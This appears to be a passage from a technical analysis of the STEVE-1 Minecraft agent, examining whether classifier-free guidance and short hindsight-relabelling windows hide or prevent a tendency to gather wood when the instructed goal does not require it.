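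In a separate comparison of relevant and irrelevant clips, STEVE-1's log collection changed differently over training depending on the clip. With the relevant clip, it stayed roughly level until 60 million frames and then rose quickly. The extra training seems to have made STEVE-1 better at collecting logs on request, rather than more inclined to collect them whatever the goal.

Leaves may be an exception. Lifshitz and colleagues checked the videos by hand and found that the agent broke wood more than leaves. Wood and leaves are next to each other on a tree, so the agent could easily be confusing the two targets.

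Guidance may also hide a weaker tendency to gather when the goal does not require it. Suppose chopping a tree scores 2.0 when the network has no goal and 1.5 when the goal is to break a flower. With the guidance strength set to 7, as in the tests with video clips, the score for chopping becomes 8 × 1.5 − 7 × 2.0 = −2.0. A network that reduces chopping only slightly for an unrelated goal would then almost stop chopping during play. The complete agent's low wood counts therefore do not show that the network itself has no tendency to chop trees. Measuring that tendency would require giving unrelated instructions with guidance switched off. Lifshitz and colleagues did run a comparison without guidance, but they gave the agent the instruction for the item they were counting.

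STEVE-1's training data may also have kept it from learning to gather when the goal does not require it. Hindsight relabelling can pair chopping with an unrelated later goal, but Lifshitz and colleagues used the same ten-second window as PTGM. If a player chopped trees for a minute and then dug a hole, nearly all the chopping would be paired with a goal taken from the chopping itself.

A longer window would give the agent more examples of chopping that merely came before a later goal, but also more examples of chopping that helped achieve one. Lifshitz and colleagues tried windows of up to 400 steps and found that performance on short tasks began to fall beyond about 200. They attribute this to actions being less related to their assigned goals. They did not test whether the agents with longer windows also collected more wood when the goal did not require it.
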